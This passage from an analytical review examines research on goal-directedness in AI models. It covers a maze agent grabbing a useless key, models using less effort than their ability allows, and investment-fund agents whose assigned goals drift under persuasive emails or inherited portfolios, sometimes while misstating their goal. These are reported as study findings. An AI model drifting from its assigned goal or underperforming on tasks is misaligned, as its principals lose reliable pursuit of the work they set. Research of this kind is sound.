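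But these are degrees of readiness to go left or right, and the model had the same goal square throughout. The results also give some support to the idea that reporting and acting rely on separate systems. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move came with a change in whether the model's reports about the maze were correct.

In a simpler version of the maze, faulty beliefs explain many of the errors. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of the maze from the same model's activations and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four moves are often good on an open grid, but luck would not produce the 88.4% found in mazes with few walls. An agent that heads for where it believes the goal is remains committed to the goal, even if it is wrong about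 the location.

Their experiment with a useless key is harder to explain by faulty beliefs. With the door removed, the key served no purpose, yet the model picked it up on 17 of 100 runs. The graded explanation is a Stroop-like conflict, in which the model has learned that keys in games are worth having and the stated goal doesn't always suppress this. The model may equally have adopted the key as a subgoal on those 17 runs and ignored it on the rest. Three-quarters of all its wrong moves went towards the key, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the key distracts the model even when it doesn't collect it. That would favour a graded pull, but the figure includes the runs on which the model collected the key, so counting wrong moves on only the other 83 would be more informative.

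### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may also pursue a goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model puts into a task:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

They estimated how well the model would do if it used its full ability, based on its performance on each part of the task alone. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's full ability would give 18 cm, and its towers average 17.1 cm, then it scores 0.7, because it gained 2.1 of the possible 3 cm over random choices. A clumsy model still scores 1 if it does its best.

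Most of the eight models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The block measurements were noisy, and the models typically took too few of them. Every model took more measurements when estimating a height was the whole task than when it was the first step of a larger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Its behavior resembles that of the adults who ignored the plus and minus signs.

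The measure is designed to rule out lack of ability, but this works only if the models try their hardest on the separate parts. Like other averages, it can't distinguish a graded goal from switching, since a model could score 0.7 by making a full effort on 70% of runs and choosing at random on the others. Counting the measurements in each run would help tell these apart.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and also on how often they rebuilt a collapsing tower. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is the best evidence for a general strength of goal pursuit, but all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks. The strength of goal pursuit also differs from the strength of an instruction. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but left them well short of what its ability allowed.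 A competing aim from training, such as finishing quickly, would have the same effect as a weak goal.

### Goals that drift over long tasks

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a model managed an investment fund for many simulated quarters. Its system prompt gave it one of two conflicting goals, maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. It then received emails and news reports containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal. For example, a fall from 80% without the pressure to 60% with it scores 0.2.

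When the prompt stated only that the goal was profit, the four models had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the model should ignore emissions reduced the drift significantly in every model. On a graded account, the added wording made the goal stronger. But it also made the goal clearer, since a manager told only to maximise profits might reasonably think that emissions still matter. And if the model drops its goal outright at some point, firmer wording may make this less likely at each step.

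Drift was worse when the models were instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The models failed to sell stocks they already held more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

In one respect this is the opposite of goal neglect. When Arike and colleagues asked the models at the end what their goal was, the ones that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal. This suggests the goal had been replaced rather than weakened, although a model could also have inferred its answer from its record of trades.

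Simple decay over time, as in Altmann and Trafton's formula, does not explain the drift well. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking quarters with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. They tentatively conclude that models continue whatever pattern their context contains. This fits the other half of Altmann and Trafton's theory, in which an old goal interferes because the person has used it so often. But drift doesn't require a rival goal, since a model that keeps writing random text also gets the maximum drift score.

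In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models hardly drifted under the same pressure for 30 quarters. But several began to drift when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. The effect was much weaker in a second setting, where the models had to rank patients in an emergency room.

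Some models recognised the right goal after taking over but did not fully pursue it. They put all new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, though the prompt required them to reinvest everything. They followed one requirement and neglected another, like the adults who repeated the right letters and ignored the sign. This produced drift scores between 0 and 1, which misleadingly make the goal look half-held. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the neglect, because the same models sold such stocks in other versions of the test.

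The clearest sign of switching comes from runs in which the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters. For the remaining ten quarters, the models nearly always followed one goal or the other completely. The forum study of 50-turn dialogues also reported mostly abrupt changes.

Yet an agent with graded weights could behave the same way. Suppose each dollar in a profitable stock adds 1 to profit and nothing to cutting emissions, and each dollar in a green stock does the reverse. If the agent puts a weight of w on profit and 1 − w on cutting emissions, a dollar is worth w in the profitable stock and 1 − w in the green one. The agent should put everything into profitable stocks if w is 0.51 and everything into green ones if it is 0.49. The researchers would need stocks with diminishing returns, so that a weight of 0.6 leads to a mixed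 portfolio, to see whether the weights vary by degrees.

### Obeying the developer and resisting drift

If a single strength determined how firmly a model holds the goal in its system prompt, models that stick to this goal in one kind of conflict should also stick to it in others. Menon and colleagues tested this by placing a user instruction to minimise emissions directly after a system prompt to maximise profits. They then compared how well the models obeyed the system prompt with how well they had resisted drift.

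| Model | Obeys the system prompt over the user | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | Adopts a new goal in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Always | Returns to the right goal | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Always | Returns to the right goal | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Third best | Continues the drift | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rarely | Continues the drift | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Rarely | Sees the right goal, pursues it poorly | Yes |

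If each model held its goal with a single strength and the tests differed only in difficulty, the model with the stronger goal would do at least as well on every test. The two GPT models fit this pattern, since they do well throughout. Qwen and Gemini do not fit it, because Qwen obeys the system prompt over the user more often than Gemini does, but only Gemini follows a changed system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning is another exception, because it nearly always gave in to the user but resisted drift better than Qwen overall. Menon and colleagues conclude that how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy (the rule that system prompts outrank users) is a poor predictor of how well it resists drift.

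This counts against a single general goal strength, as does the failure of probes to transfer between kinds of instruction. It counts against the idea more strongly than the similar rankings in the block-stacking tasks support it, because here the goal and setting stayed much the same and only the source of the opposition changed. The evidence is limited to a handful of models, with ten runs per test.

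A more modest graded account is still possible, in which a model gives separate weights to the system prompt, the user's latest message and its own earlier actions, as the additive rule allows. Gemini would then give users a large weight and its own past actions a smaller one, and Qwen would do the reverse. Giving in to a user also doesn't have to mean that the original goal was weak. Menon and colleagues suggest that Gemini actively chooses to put the user first, and a model that treats users as entitled to change the task has a reason to drop even a firmly held goal. They could test this by stating in the system prompt that users may not change the goal. If Gemini then pursued profit as reliably as the GPT models, its earlier failures would reflect how much authority it gives users. If it still gave in, a weak goal or a switch to the user's goal would be the more likely explanation.
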